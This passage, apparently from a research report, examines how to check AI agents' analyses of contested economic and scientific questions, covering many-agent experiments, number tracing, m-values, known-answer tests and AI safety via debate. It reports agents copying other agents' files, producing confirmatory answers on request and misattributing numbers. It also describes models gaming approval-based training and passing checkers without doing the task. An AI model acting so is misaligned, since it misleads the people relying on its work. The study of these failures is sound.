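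Agents running the same model also tended strongly to use the same method. To judge whether prices were efficient, meaning that past price changes could not predict later ones, 87 percent of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 measured the correlation between successive changes. Every agent running Claude Opus 4.6 instead compared how much prices varied over longer and shorter intervals. Someone who chose one of these models for its cost or speed would therefore have unknowingly chosen a research method too.

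### Review and imitation

After the agents had worked alone, Gao and Xiao sent each one written comments from two AI reviewers and let it revise its report. In a third stage, every agent received the five reports that the AI reviewers had rated highest. The table gives the interquartile range of the estimates at each stage, in percentage points a year. The quoted spread is the gap between the best buying and selling prices. The realised spread is the part of that gap kept by the traders who supply those prices, and price impact is how far a trade moves the price.

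| | Working alone | After AI review | After the top-rated reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realised spread | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

The comments did not bring the agents' estimates closer together. In response to them, 42 percent of the agents changed what they measured, but each agent had received different criticism, and about as many moved away from the typical estimate as towards it.

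The top-rated reports had a much larger effect, mostly because agents imitated them. Four of the five reports used the same measure of price impact, and 58 of the 60 agents that had used the main alternative switched to match them. For trading volume, two reports counted dollars, two counted shares and one counted trades. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, and of the 60 that had used shares, 41 switched to dollars. Reading the reports gave an agent no reason to drop a measure it had chosen for a good reason. For market efficiency and volatility, the reports introduced new options that agents adopted inconsistently, so the agents' estimates spread further apart.

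The narrower ranges therefore do not show that the later estimates are more accurate. In addition, the AI reviewers that chose the five reports ran on the same two models as the agents, so they may have chosen those reports partly because they shared the reviewers' own tendencies.

Keeping the agents independent took some effort. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that in trial runs without strict separation, agents found other agents' files on the same computer and copied their results.

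### Which models the experiments tested

| Experiment | Models | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham | Claude Code | 300 |
| Miao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a repeat on GPT-5.4 | 160 in the main experiment |
| Gao and Xiao | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 150 |
| Bertran and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, two Qwen3 models | 4,946 |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | 40 with the standard prompt |

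Models released since then will probably make fewer outright mistakes, as the differences between models in Bertran and colleagues' experiment suggest. The auditor rejected 48 percent of the runs from one of the Qwen models but only 18 percent of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5. It rejected 5 percent of Sonnet's runs under the neutral prompt, but between 41 and 48 percent when the prompt asked for confirmation, so a model that usually works carefully can still produce the answer a user asks for. Later training may reduce this tendency, and not every model has to share it, since Codex responded only weakly to the confirmatory prompt in Alizadeh and colleagues' study.

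Better models can't remove the disagreement caused by vague questions. If a question doesn't specify whether "volume" means dollars or shares, even a more capable model can't tell which is meant. Better models might hide the disagreement, though, because if training makes a model use the same measure every time, its copies will agree more often without being right more often.

### What agreement among copies is worth

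Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage of their experiment with 35 Codex agents, and 34 of them measured trading volume in shares, which showed a decline. Of the Claude Opus 4.6 agents, 80 percent measured it in dollars, which showed growth. A user who ran only one of these models would have seen most agents agree, but the direction of the trend would have depended on which model the user chose.

Copies of one model share its habits, so their errors have a common part that does not average out. If S is the typical size of the shared error and O is the typical size of each copy's own error, the typical error of an average over n copies is:

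√(S² + O² ÷ n)

Suppose the shared error is typically 2 points and each copy's own error 1 point:

| Analyses averaged | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One copy | 2.24 |
| 10 copies of one model | 2.02 |
| 1,000 copies of one model | 2.00 |
| One copy each of four models with unrelated errors | 1.12 |

Four unrelated analysts do better here than a thousand copies of one analyst, for the same reason that Leamer wanted economists to look for different kinds of evidence. The last row is optimistic for AI, though, because models from different companies learn from many of the same papers and textbooks, and their errors are probably related.

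Agreement between copies still helps catch random slips, such as a misread column or a faulty line of code. It is also reassuring when a question leaves little to interpret. The Claude and Codex agents both found that the quoted spread had narrowed by about 6.2 percent a year, and there is little reason to doubt this result because the instructions defined the spread exactly. Disagreement can be more informative, because copies that reach different answers from the same data reveal a choice that the question left open.

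Estimating a minimum wage's effect on employment differs from measuring a spread because the answer depends on an identifying assumption. All 150 agents in Cunningham's first wave worked without control variables, so they relied on unadjusted parallel trends. If that assumption is wrong, all 150 estimates are biased, and running another thousand agents would not reveal the bias.

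## What can be checked in an AI analysis when the true answer is unknown

An AI agent's answer to a contested question depends on several smaller claims, and people or programs can check some of these separately even when nobody knows the true answer. Suppose an agent had produced Card and Krueger's 1994 estimate that New Jersey's minimum wage increase added 2.75 workers per fast-food restaurant.

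| Claim | In the New Jersey example | Who or what can check it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number comes from the stated output | The results file gives 2.75 as New Jersey's change minus Pennsylvania's | A program that compares the report with the files | Almost nothing |
| The code runs and does what the text says | The code counts each part-time worker as half a full-time one | Another programmer or agent with the code and data | Hours of work, or tens of dollars for an agent |
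| The method measures the stated effect if its assumptions hold | Given parallel trends, subtracting Pennsylvania's change leaves the effect of the law | An expert, or a test on simulated data | Hours or days of skilled work |
| The assumptions hold | Without the law, New Jersey's restaurants would also have lost 2.16 workers each | Nobody can confirm this, but other comparisons can count against it | Months or years of research |
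| The conclusion applies elsewhere | A much larger increase today would not cost jobs either | Researchers with data from other places and years | Years of waiting |

The assumptions are especially hard to check. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had one AI model carry out 200 complete social-science studies. The AI did everything in half of the studies. In the other half, fixed programs prepared the data and ran the regressions, and a person had to approve the question, the causal strategy and the final paper. Human supervision helped least with the assumptions.

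Expert reviewers judged the reported results consistent with the underlying estimates in 29 percent of the unsupervised studies and 78 percent of the supervised ones. They judged the causal strategy credible in 31 percent of the unsupervised studies and 65 percent of the supervised ones. The supervised studies that fell short on causal strategy often relied on an implausible assumption, such as parallel trends. Zhu and colleagues emphasise that critical failures fell from 72 to 16 percent with supervision, but 35 percent of the supervised studies lacked a credible causal strategy, so some of these were not counted as critical failures.

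*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) points out that an author works out an argument once, while each reader who wants to check it must reconstruct it from the prose, including any assumptions the author left unstated. AI has made plausible papers much easier to write but not much easier to check. Ma proposes publishing a map of each paper's claims, evidence and assumptions alongside the text. For New Jersey, the map would show that the 2.75 depends on the assumption of parallel trends. This would make the assumption easier to find but no more likely to be true. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) also proposes that agents link each claim to its evidence, and would count the effort an audit takes as one measure of a report's quality.

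### Tracing the numbers

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found that searching an AI agent's files for a reported number catches few unsupported results. The study used papers from a benchmark in which nine AI agents each attempted 15 open research problems, mostly in the physical sciences. Human readers tried to trace 211 reported results and found that 53 lacked proper support. Of these, 47 did appear in the agent's files but referred to something else. One paper presented the baseline's result as the new method's, and another reported a program's running time as a scientific finding. A simple search accepted between 87 and 95 percent of the unsupported numbers.

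In the New Jersey example, a search for 2.75 would succeed even if that number came from a different sample of restaurants. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the results file. It repeats the comparison with ten nearby values, such as 2.73 and 2.77, and certifies the reported number only if it matches better than all of them.

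The program certified 85 numbers, 78 of which had proper support. It certified only about a quarter of the results, but most of the others were also traceable, so the lack of a certificate is not evidence of an error. A language model given the same evidence accepted far more of the supported numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. In a smaller set of results not used to tune the methods, 51 of the 52 numbers that both the program and the model accepted were sound.

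### Running the code again

Repeating a particular run of an AI agent requires its run logs or random seeds (the settings that fix a program's random choices) as well as its code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 AI research systems and found that 83 percent had released code, but only 38 percent had released run logs or seeds.

Code can run without doing what the paper describes. In the benchmark papers, an AI judge found a mismatch in 52 percent of its checks comparing code with paper, but it found results typed directly into the code in only 1 percent of its checks for that problem. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training, but its logs showed 320. These verdicts depend partly on which model is judging. The benchmark's official judge passed 6 of 30 sampled papers for integrity, and a different model with the same instructions passed 12.

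A separate reviewing agent can catch serious mistakes. When Gao and Xiao used agents to re-analyse ten published papers, the reviewing agents found five errors serious enough to stop the work until someone fixed them. They also caught an invalid procedure that an agent had labelled a randomisation test and that would have produced a plausible number.

### What the final report cannot reveal

A reviewer cannot detect some faults from the finished work alone. For example, the approved plan for the New Jersey study might require results for both the number of workers and their total hours, or only for the number of workers. If an agent reports only the number of workers, a reviewer who has not seen the plan cannot know whether the report is complete.

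*What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) makes this argument and illustrates it with a small test. Eighteen AI judges reviewed eight invented study packages, each with one planted fault, without seeing the approved plans. Between 16 and 18 judges noticed each fault that left a contradiction in the package, such as a broad claim beside narrow evidence, but only one or two noticed each fault that was a missing item. No judge called a faulty package clean, so the judges mostly abstained when they lacked information.

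A simple program caught all eight faults, but it had the approved plans and a rule written for each fault, so the comparison does not show that programs are better judges. The test is also very small, the researchers wrote the cases themselves, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. But the logical point does not depend on the test.

Waks and Glocker propose recording the plan before the work starts, in a place where the agent cannot edit it. If the plan lists 24 runs and the agent reports 20, a reviewer can ask about the other four. Like Clemens and Strain's pre-analysis plan, this record cannot prevent an analysis from relying on a false assumption.

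### How unusual an estimate is

Even a complete and accurate report may present one favourable analysis out of many. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with the m-value, short for multiverse value. AI agents with opposing and neutral beliefs produce thousands of analyses of the same data, and a reviewing model removes those with major errors. The m-value then gives the reported result's position among the rest:

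m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses at or below the reported result) and (share at or above it)

If 1,000 analyses of the New Jersey data passed review and 40 of them gave 2.75 or more, the m-value would be 2 × 0.04 = 0.08. The m-value measures how often other acceptable analyses of the same data would give a result this extreme, whereas a p-value is the probability that a single fixed analysis would give a result at least this extreme if there were no effect.

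Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for the human teams' results on immigration and social policy. One analysis found that immigration reduced support for social programmes, with an estimate 12.2 standard errors below zero. Its p-value is practically zero, but its m-value is 0.03, which means that about 1.5 percent of the agents' 4,392 analyses, or roughly 66, produced estimates at least that far below zero. The middle 95 percent of the agents' results ranged from 5.3 standard errors below zero to 2.9 above.

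If the human results had been typical draws from the agents' analyses, 5 percent of them would have had m-values below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5 percent, which Miao and colleagues interpret as a sign of selective reporting. Other explanations are possible. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried. The agents' standard errors had also been corrected, so a human team that underestimated its own standard error would look extreme even if it had not reported selectively.

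An analysis with a low m-value can still be correct. In the DACA study, only a minority of teams defined the eligible group exactly as instructed, so the most accurate estimates could have looked unusual. The m-value also depends on which agents and prompts produce the comparison set. In this case the choice of model made little difference, since a set rebuilt with a different company's agents agreed with the original on 93 percent of the results that counted as extreme. The original set cost about $100 to produce.

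### Agentic multiverse analysis

Gao and Xiao instead collect and grade the alternatives before anyone sees a new result. In their agentic multiverse analysis, one agent first reproduces a paper's published estimate. Another lists the choices the researchers could have made differently, and a third grades each option as valid, questionable or invalid and picks the significance test. Further agents then run between about 100 and 250 combinations and review the code. Each paper took a median of 3.2 hours of agent time and cost $56.

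They applied the method to ten papers from a management journal, which they did not name. The agents reproduced every published estimate, but Gao and Xiao had only chosen papers with enough data and code to make that possible. The table shows how often the valid alternatives had the published sign, and how often they were also statistically significant:

| Paper | Same sign | Same sign and significant | Main finding |
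|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | Direction holds, but the typical effect is half as large |
| B | 72% | 9% | The paper treated related observations as independent |
| C | 95% | 3% | The paper treated related observations as independent |
| D, first outcome | 99% | 78% | Result largely holds |
| D, second outcome | 40% | 7% | Data exist only for a selected group |
| E | 22% | 0% | Units already treated served as controls |
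| F, main result | 100% | 67% | Result largely holds |
| F, secondary result | 68% | 20% | Depends on how the treatment enters the model |
| G | 95% | 17% | Depends on data cleaning and the significance test |
| H | 77% | 0% | Fails a test based on the random assignment |
| I | 64% | 10% | Groups were already diverging before the treatment |
| J | 93% | 47% | An "effect" appears before the treatment |

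Most results kept their direction, but many lost statistical significance. Paper E had the flaw from the example of States A and B. When the agents removed already-treated units from the comparison group, most of its estimates changed sign. The agents also checked the papers' claims about their own robustness. In five of the ten papers, an explicit claim was false in the paper's own data. One paper stated that grouping observations differently did not change the results, but every main estimate lost significance under that grouping.

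These percentages do not measure the probability that a paper is right. A true effect can lose significance in many specifications because the sample is small. The ten papers were also not a random sample of the journal. The results also depend on which model runs the process. When a second company's model repeated it, the overall verdicts agreed for six of the ten papers. For Paper H, the second model chose a different significance test and found that 38 percent of specifications supported the published conclusion, while the first model had found none. For Paper I, the second model never proposed adjusting for the earlier trends, and the share was 46 percent instead of the first model's 10 percent.

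### Biases that every specification shares

Suppose that a local slump cost Pennsylvania's restaurants two workers each, and that New Jersey escaped it. The true effect of the minimum wage would then be 0.75 rather than 2.75. An agent could count part-time workers differently, drop one restaurant chain or exclude restaurants that closed, and each change might move the estimate a little. But every version that uses Pennsylvania as the control would still be about 2 too high:

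estimate = true effect + shared bias + effect of the specification's own choices

Changing the specification reveals only the last term. The estimate of 2.75 could be positive in all 200 versions, with an m-value close to 1, and still be wrong by 2 workers. Bounds like those of Manski and Pepper avoid relying on one assumption, but they are often too wide to answer the question.

In Paper J, 91 of 192 specifications showed a significant treatment effect in the published direction. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 90 of those 91 also showed an apparent effect before the treatment took place, which the treatment could not have caused. A comparison that followed the same units over time largely avoided this problem, and its estimate was close to zero.

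### Tests with known answers

A known-answer test applies a method to a problem whose true answer is known. The easiest version uses simulated data to which a researcher has added a known effect. The example of States A and B was a small test of this kind. It was built so that both states lost jobs, yet the regression gave an effect of zero. A simulation can expose a method that fails even when its assumptions hold, but it can't test whether parallel trends hold in the real world, because the researcher chooses whether the simulated trends are parallel.

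Tests on real records are harder to pass. A researcher can pretend that randomly chosen states raised their minimum wage in years when nothing changed, much as Donohue and Wolfers shuffled the counties' homicide records, and check whether the method finds an effect. But legislators don't raise the minimum wage at random times, so a method can pass this test and still give biased estimates for real laws.

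Gao and Xiao ran a similar test on Paper H, in which the treatment was randomly assigned. They repeatedly redrew the assignment with no effect built in, so the estimates should have averaged zero. Instead, the estimates averaged about four fifths of the published effect, because the paper's model had picked up a difference between the groups that existed before the treatment. Correcting this reduced the estimate by about 40 percent and left it far from statistically significant.

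Negative controls test the actual comparison in a case where no effect should exist, for example by looking for a law's effect on employment before the law was passed. They are among the few practical checks on an identifying assumption. Passing one is only limited evidence for the assumption, because a slump that began in the same month as the law would not show up in earlier data.

The strongest tests compare a statistical estimate with an experiment. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, used a randomised trial of a programme that gave disadvantaged Americans temporary jobs and support. Among men, the programme raised annual earnings by about $900. LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with people from national surveys, as an economist without a trial would have to do. The estimates varied widely, and some implied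 that the programme had lowered the men's earnings by thousands of dollars a year. Even models that passed the usual specification tests could be wrong.

Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba later came much closer to the experimental result by matching participants to survey respondents with similar past earnings. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd then found that this success depended on which participants the analysis included. Everyone who worked on the problem after LaLonde knew the experimental result before starting, which makes it easy to stop adjusting a model once it gives that result.

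The RCT-DUPLICATE project used American insurance records to imitate 32 randomised drug trials, much as Hernán and colleagues had used the nurses' records to imitate the hormone trial. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2023) report that about two thirds of their estimates fell within the corresponding trial's confidence interval, and that the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the records could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. The team divided the trials this way after seeing the results, so the contrast is less reliable than the overall correlation.

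The answers to famous tests are probably in AI agents' training data, so an agent could reproduce LaLonde's experimental result from memory, as some agents did with published findings about red cards. Registering a prediction before the data exist rules out recall. Patorno, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2019) used insurance records to predict the result of a diabetes trial that had not yet reported. They estimated that one drug led to 0.91 times as many heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths as another, and the trial later found a ratio of 0.98. Both confidence intervals included 1, so the analysis had correctly suggested no clear difference.

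Predictions are less useful for checking an analysis of minimum wages because no trial will follow. One agent might expect restaurant jobs in a state to fall by 1 percent anyway and by another 1 percent because of a higher minimum wage. A second agent might expect a 2 percent fall anyway and no effect from the law. Both predict a 2 percent fall, so the new data cannot show which is right about the minimum wage.

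### Whether success carries over

If a method does well on questions with known answers, that is a reason to trust it on an unanswered question only if it would make similar errors on both. For example, insurance records cover thousands of patients and include much of what influenced their doctors' choice of drug. Minimum wage studies compare a few dozen states, where legislators made the choice for political reasons. A method could handle confounding well in the insurance records and badly in the wage studies. Researchers also run experiments mainly on questions that are quick and cheap to test, and those are the least likely to stay contested.

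An agent's failure rate on one dataset may not carry over to another. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the unsupervised AI failed in 64 percent of studies that used UK Biobank, a health database that appears in thousands of published papers, and in 88 percent of those that used population registers from Qing-dynasty China, which hardly any papers mention. With only 25 studies per dataset, chance could explain much of the gap, but testing the agent only on familiar data would not have revealed its failure rate on the registers.

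Bayes' rule shows how much the similarity of errors matters. Suppose that an agent's method is equally likely to be sound or badly biased on minimum wages, and that it passes a test based on a drug trial. A sound method would pass 90 percent of the time. Let q be the chance that a method biased on minimum wages would also pass. Then:

probability that the method is sound = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × q)

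| Chance that a biased method passes (q) | Probability of soundness after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (errors much alike) | 82% | 11% |
| 0.8 (errors mostly different) | 53% | 33% |
| 0.9 (errors unrelated) | 50% | 50% |

If the errors are mostly different, a pass barely raises the probability that the method is sound, while a failure lowers it noticeably. Repeated passes raise it only slowly. Ten independent passes with q at 0.8 bring it to 76 percent, but two with q at 0.2 bring it to 95 percent.

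Nobody can measure q for minimum wages, because that would require knowing which methods are biased. It is probably lowest for negative controls that use the same states, years and laws as the estimate. Jobs that pay well above the minimum are one candidate, but economists disagree about whether the law affects those jobs, so in this test too they dispute the answer that is supposed to be known.

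## Choosing between AI analyses that disagree

Suppose a state government asks two AI agents whether a higher minimum wage would reduce restaurant jobs. One reports a 3 percent loss and the other reports none. Both used real data, their code runs, and each conclusion follows from its stated assumptions. The official who has to choose between them knows less about the subject than either agent. A review may not distinguish between the reports, since reports written from opposite beliefs passed at similar rates in the experiment by Miao and colleagues.

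### Debate as a method of oversight

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI agents argue in front of the person who has to choose between them. Each agent answers the same question. They may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. They then take turns making short statements, and the human judge picks as the sole winner the agent that gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train a model by having it debate copies of itself many times and rewarding the winner.

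The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Suppose an agent claims that restaurants in 1,024 counties employ 5 million people, when the payroll records add up to 4.9 million. The judge cannot add up all the records, so the opponent asks the agent for separate totals for each half of the counties. If they sum to 5 million, at least one of them is false, and the opponent points to it. The agent must then split that half in the same way. After ten splits, each of which the judge checks with one addition, one county remains (1,024 ÷ 2¹⁰ = 1). The judge then compares the agent's figure for that county with its payroll record.

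Irving and colleagues used a similar example about counting prime numbers to illustrate a result from the theory of computation. A judge who can do only short calculations can check a single agent's answer if it comes with a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer would take. They called this an analogy because real agents don't play perfectly. Their design also assumed that the honest agent could carry out exponentially many steps relative to the size of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced rules under which the honest agent needs far fewer steps, even if the dishonest agent can use exponentially many.

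In a small test of the original idea, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When two agents argued for different digits and took turns choosing the pixels, the honest agent won 88.9 percent of the time. The dishonest agent could choose misleading pixels but could not change their colour.

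### When nobody can reveal the answer

That restriction matters because a debate has to end at something the judge can see. Irving and colleagues point out that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

In a debate between AI agents about Card and Krueger's estimate that New Jersey's minimum wage increase added 2.75 workers per restaurant, an agent that miscounted part-time workers would lose, because its opponent could show the judge the relevant line of code. But if the agents honestly disagree about whether New Jersey's restaurants would have lost 2.16 workers each without the law, neither can prove the other wrong, because there is no record of what would have happened. One can cite the restaurants that already paid more than $5.00, the other can cite possible local troubles in Pennsylvania, and the judge has to decide which sounds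 more likely.

An honest agent could say that the data do not settle the matter. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward an agent that admits ignorance, provided it can defend that admission against its opponent. For the state government, the winning answer might then be that the evidence supports a loss of 3 percent under one assumption and no loss under another. It is hard to decide how often such answers should win. Agents have no reason to look for evidence if these answers always win, but if they win too rarely, agents learn to sound certain, and the judge may never find out that they should have admitted ignorance.

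Debate also suits some kinds of evidence better than others. To keep debates short, Irving and colleagues let an agent win by exposing a flaw in just one of its opponent's arguments. That works for a proof, which fails if one step is wrong, but the case against smoking rested on many lines of evidence, each with its own weakness. Fisher had found a real oddity in Doll and Hill's figures on inhaling, and a judge who applied the rule strictly might have declared him the winner. Under the proposed remedy, debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that a weak point counts against them only if they overstated it. But people often find such arguments hard to judge, a limitation acknowledged in the proposal.

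### Debates about disputed claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested AI debate on subjects about which the judges already had strong opinions (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025). They took 121 claims about COVID-19 that fact-checkers had compared with scientific papers, such as whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, and recruited as judges 34 Americans with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics, who thought that people had made the virus and that vaccines or masks did not work. Each judge rated a claim as true or false, questioned either two AI debaters over three rounds or a single AI adviser, and then rated the claim again. The adviser had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

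| Correct answers | Before debate | After debate | Before adviser | After adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were right about 10 percentage points more often after a debate than after hearing one adviser. Among sceptics the advantage was less than 5 points and could be due to chance. In 140 sessions, the single adviser argued against a judge who had started with the correct answer, and the judge gave up that answer in about half of them.

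The comparison is somewhat biased towards debate, because the judges had already done the adviser sessions when they judged the debates. Rahman and colleagues also invited back only 51 of the 68 judges, choosing those who had engaged most thoughtfully. Before the debates, these judges were only slightly more accurate than the full group had been before meeting the adviser, but they may have been better at using what they heard.

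A larger problem is that these claims had known answers, unlike contested questions. The researchers looked for web sources for the debaters to cite and found plenty for the correct side, but often had to search unreliable sites for the other. In a debate about saturated fat, by contrast, both agents could cite randomised trials in good journals. The experiment therefore shows that debate can help people recognise what the scientific literature already supports, which is useful when the public is divided over something researchers agree on.

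For claims about climate, Rahman and colleagues used only AI judges, whose accuracy varied less after debates than after hearing a single adviser. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges given the backgrounds and beliefs of the human participants were right 78.5 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1 percent for people. The AI judges' higher accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the model may have read about many of these claims during training.

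Judges' beliefs probably matter more when the facts are less clear. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), AI judges assessed debates on subjective questions, and their prior beliefs significantly influenced their verdicts. If AI debaters also argue better for the side they already favour, as the paper found, a debate between two copies of one model is uneven.

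### What a judge's agreement measures

An agent's style of argument may also sway a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and choose between the culprit and an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, while the facts of the story stayed the same. The style moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not the side was right.

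The researchers kept only rewritten debates that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so an average debate might be less misleading. People were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this difference, because there were only four stories, each with a fixed order, and the pair in which that side spoke second may have been harder. Across both orders, people did little better than chance, even though each story had a known answer and the debaters could not invent facts. Liu and colleagues note that the effects may differ in scientific disputes.

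*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI can change people's minds when nobody argues back. The study included nearly 19,000 text conversations, most about British policy issues. In one experiment, elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them 4.6 points more.

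The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to replies of human length and speed, the systems made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Thirteen averages are too few to show precisely how much accuracy matters, but listeners were poor at detecting falsehoods, as their sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

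A debate has an opponent who can point out false claims, so these results do not transfer directly. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again, typically ten months later, the effect had also shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a debate judge decides straight away, when persuasion is strongest. Limiting the length of statements, as in the original design, should help, though it also makes it harder to present a case that depends on many studies.

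A simple check is to run each debate twice, with the agents switching sides. If the same agent wins both times, the verdict probably reflects skill in argument. When the same answer wins both times, the verdict may reflect the evidence or what the judge already believed, and on a contested question the judge has no independent way to tell which.

### Training on approval or consensus

Training can introduce the same weakness into a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will prefer. Liu and colleagues point out that these preferences can depend on an answer's length, persuasiveness or agreement with the grader's views.

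Suppose economists grade reports on the minimum wage, and 70 percent of them expect no job losses. Each grader approves sound reports more often than flawed ones, but also prefers reports that agree with them. The approval rates below are invented:

| Report | Graders who expect no losses | Graders who expect losses | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, finds no losses | 90% | 50% | 78% |
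| Flawed, finds no losses | 80% | 40% | 68% |
| Sound, finds losses | 50% | 90% | 62% |
| Flawed, finds losses | 40% | 80% | 52% |

A flawed report that finds no losses earns more approval than a sound report that finds them, so training pushes the model towards the majority's conclusion whatever the data show. If the model can also infer from the wording of the request who is grading, it can raise its approval to 90 percent by giving each economist the answer that economist expects.

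Choosing equal numbers of graders from each camp removes the panel's bias toward one conclusion. Sound reports then score 70 percent and flawed ones 60 percent, whichever conclusion they reach. But the model still has no incentive to find out which conclusion is true, and somebody has to decide which camps belong on the panel. Irving and colleagues suggest correcting individual bias by majority vote among judges, but a majority vote preserves any error that most judges share.

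Rewarding a model for matching the scientific consensus also trains it to repeat the experts' mistakes. If experts are right on 90 of 100 questions, a model that matches them perfectly is wrong on the same 10. A model trained this way on the medical opinion of the mid-1990s would probably have learned to answer that hormone therapy protects the heart. Answering that it doesn't would have lowered the model's reward, even though the later trial supported that answer.

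Developers can avoid relying on human opinion by rewarding models for answers that a program can verify. Ding and colleagues observe that AI research systems have succeeded most clearly where answers could be checked automatically, as with mathematical proofs. No such checker exists for the effect of a minimum wage, and success on questions with known answers may not carry over to it. Checkers can also be incomplete, so a model may learn to pass the check without doing the intended task.

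Another option is to help people judge the analyses better. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists that direct attention to evidence, logic and replies to objections. In their experiment, people who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. But these people may have been better judges to begin with. Even if a checklist works, it can only direct attention to existing evidence.

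### Agreeing on a test in advance

When human scientists can't settle a dispute by argument, they can use an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together and agree on what each outcome would mean before seeing the results. A neutral colleague often acts as referee. This prevents the losing side from finding fault with the method afterwards, which is how many disputes over diet trials continued.

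Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) used it to study whether money makes people happier. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had collected 1.7 million reports from about 33,000 working adults through their phones, found that happiness kept rising well beyond that. Barbara Mellers, also a psychologist, acted as referee.

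The three researchers proposed that both results could be right if the levelling-off occurred only among unhappy people, and they tested this on Killingsworth's data. Happiness stopped rising at an income of about $100,000 among roughly the least happy fifth, but kept rising among everyone else. The two studies had in effect measured different things. The 2010 survey asked yes-or-no questions that most people answered positively, so it could distinguish degrees of unhappiness but not degrees of happiness.

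This dispute was easier than the others in one important respect. The collaborators had to agree on how happiness varies with income, not on whether income causes it, so they could answer the question from the data without an identifying assumption. The hormone dispute was harder, and there too it helped that Hernán's team included researchers from both the nurses' cohort and the trial.

Economists could still use the method on parts of the minimum wage dispute. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez divide employment by a fixed population, while Dube divides it by the current one. The right choice depends on why people left the states that raised their minimum wage. If they left because they lost jobs, most of them should be low-paid workers. If house prices drove them out, they should include many people whose pay the law did not affect. Both camps could commit to that test before anyone looked at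 the records.

AI agents could reduce the work such collaborations require. They could run each camp's preferred analysis on simulated data to find a test where their predictions differ, write code that both camps inspect, and repeat the agreed analysis with many small variations. They could not replace the opponents, because an agent told to argue like Neumark can accept a test that Neumark would reject, and its concession does not commit him or anyone else to accept the result.

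### Whether verification is possible

The most pessimistic position is that nobody can verify an AI's answer to a contested question. The National Research Council similarly judged human research on the death penalty uninformative about deterrence, and its reasons apply equally to an AI that analyses the same data. Ding and colleagues are less pessimistic, but they consider checking claims harder than producing them. Of the nine systems in their survey that ran a full research cycle on their own, only one had outside validation built into the cycle, and that system predates agents built on language models.

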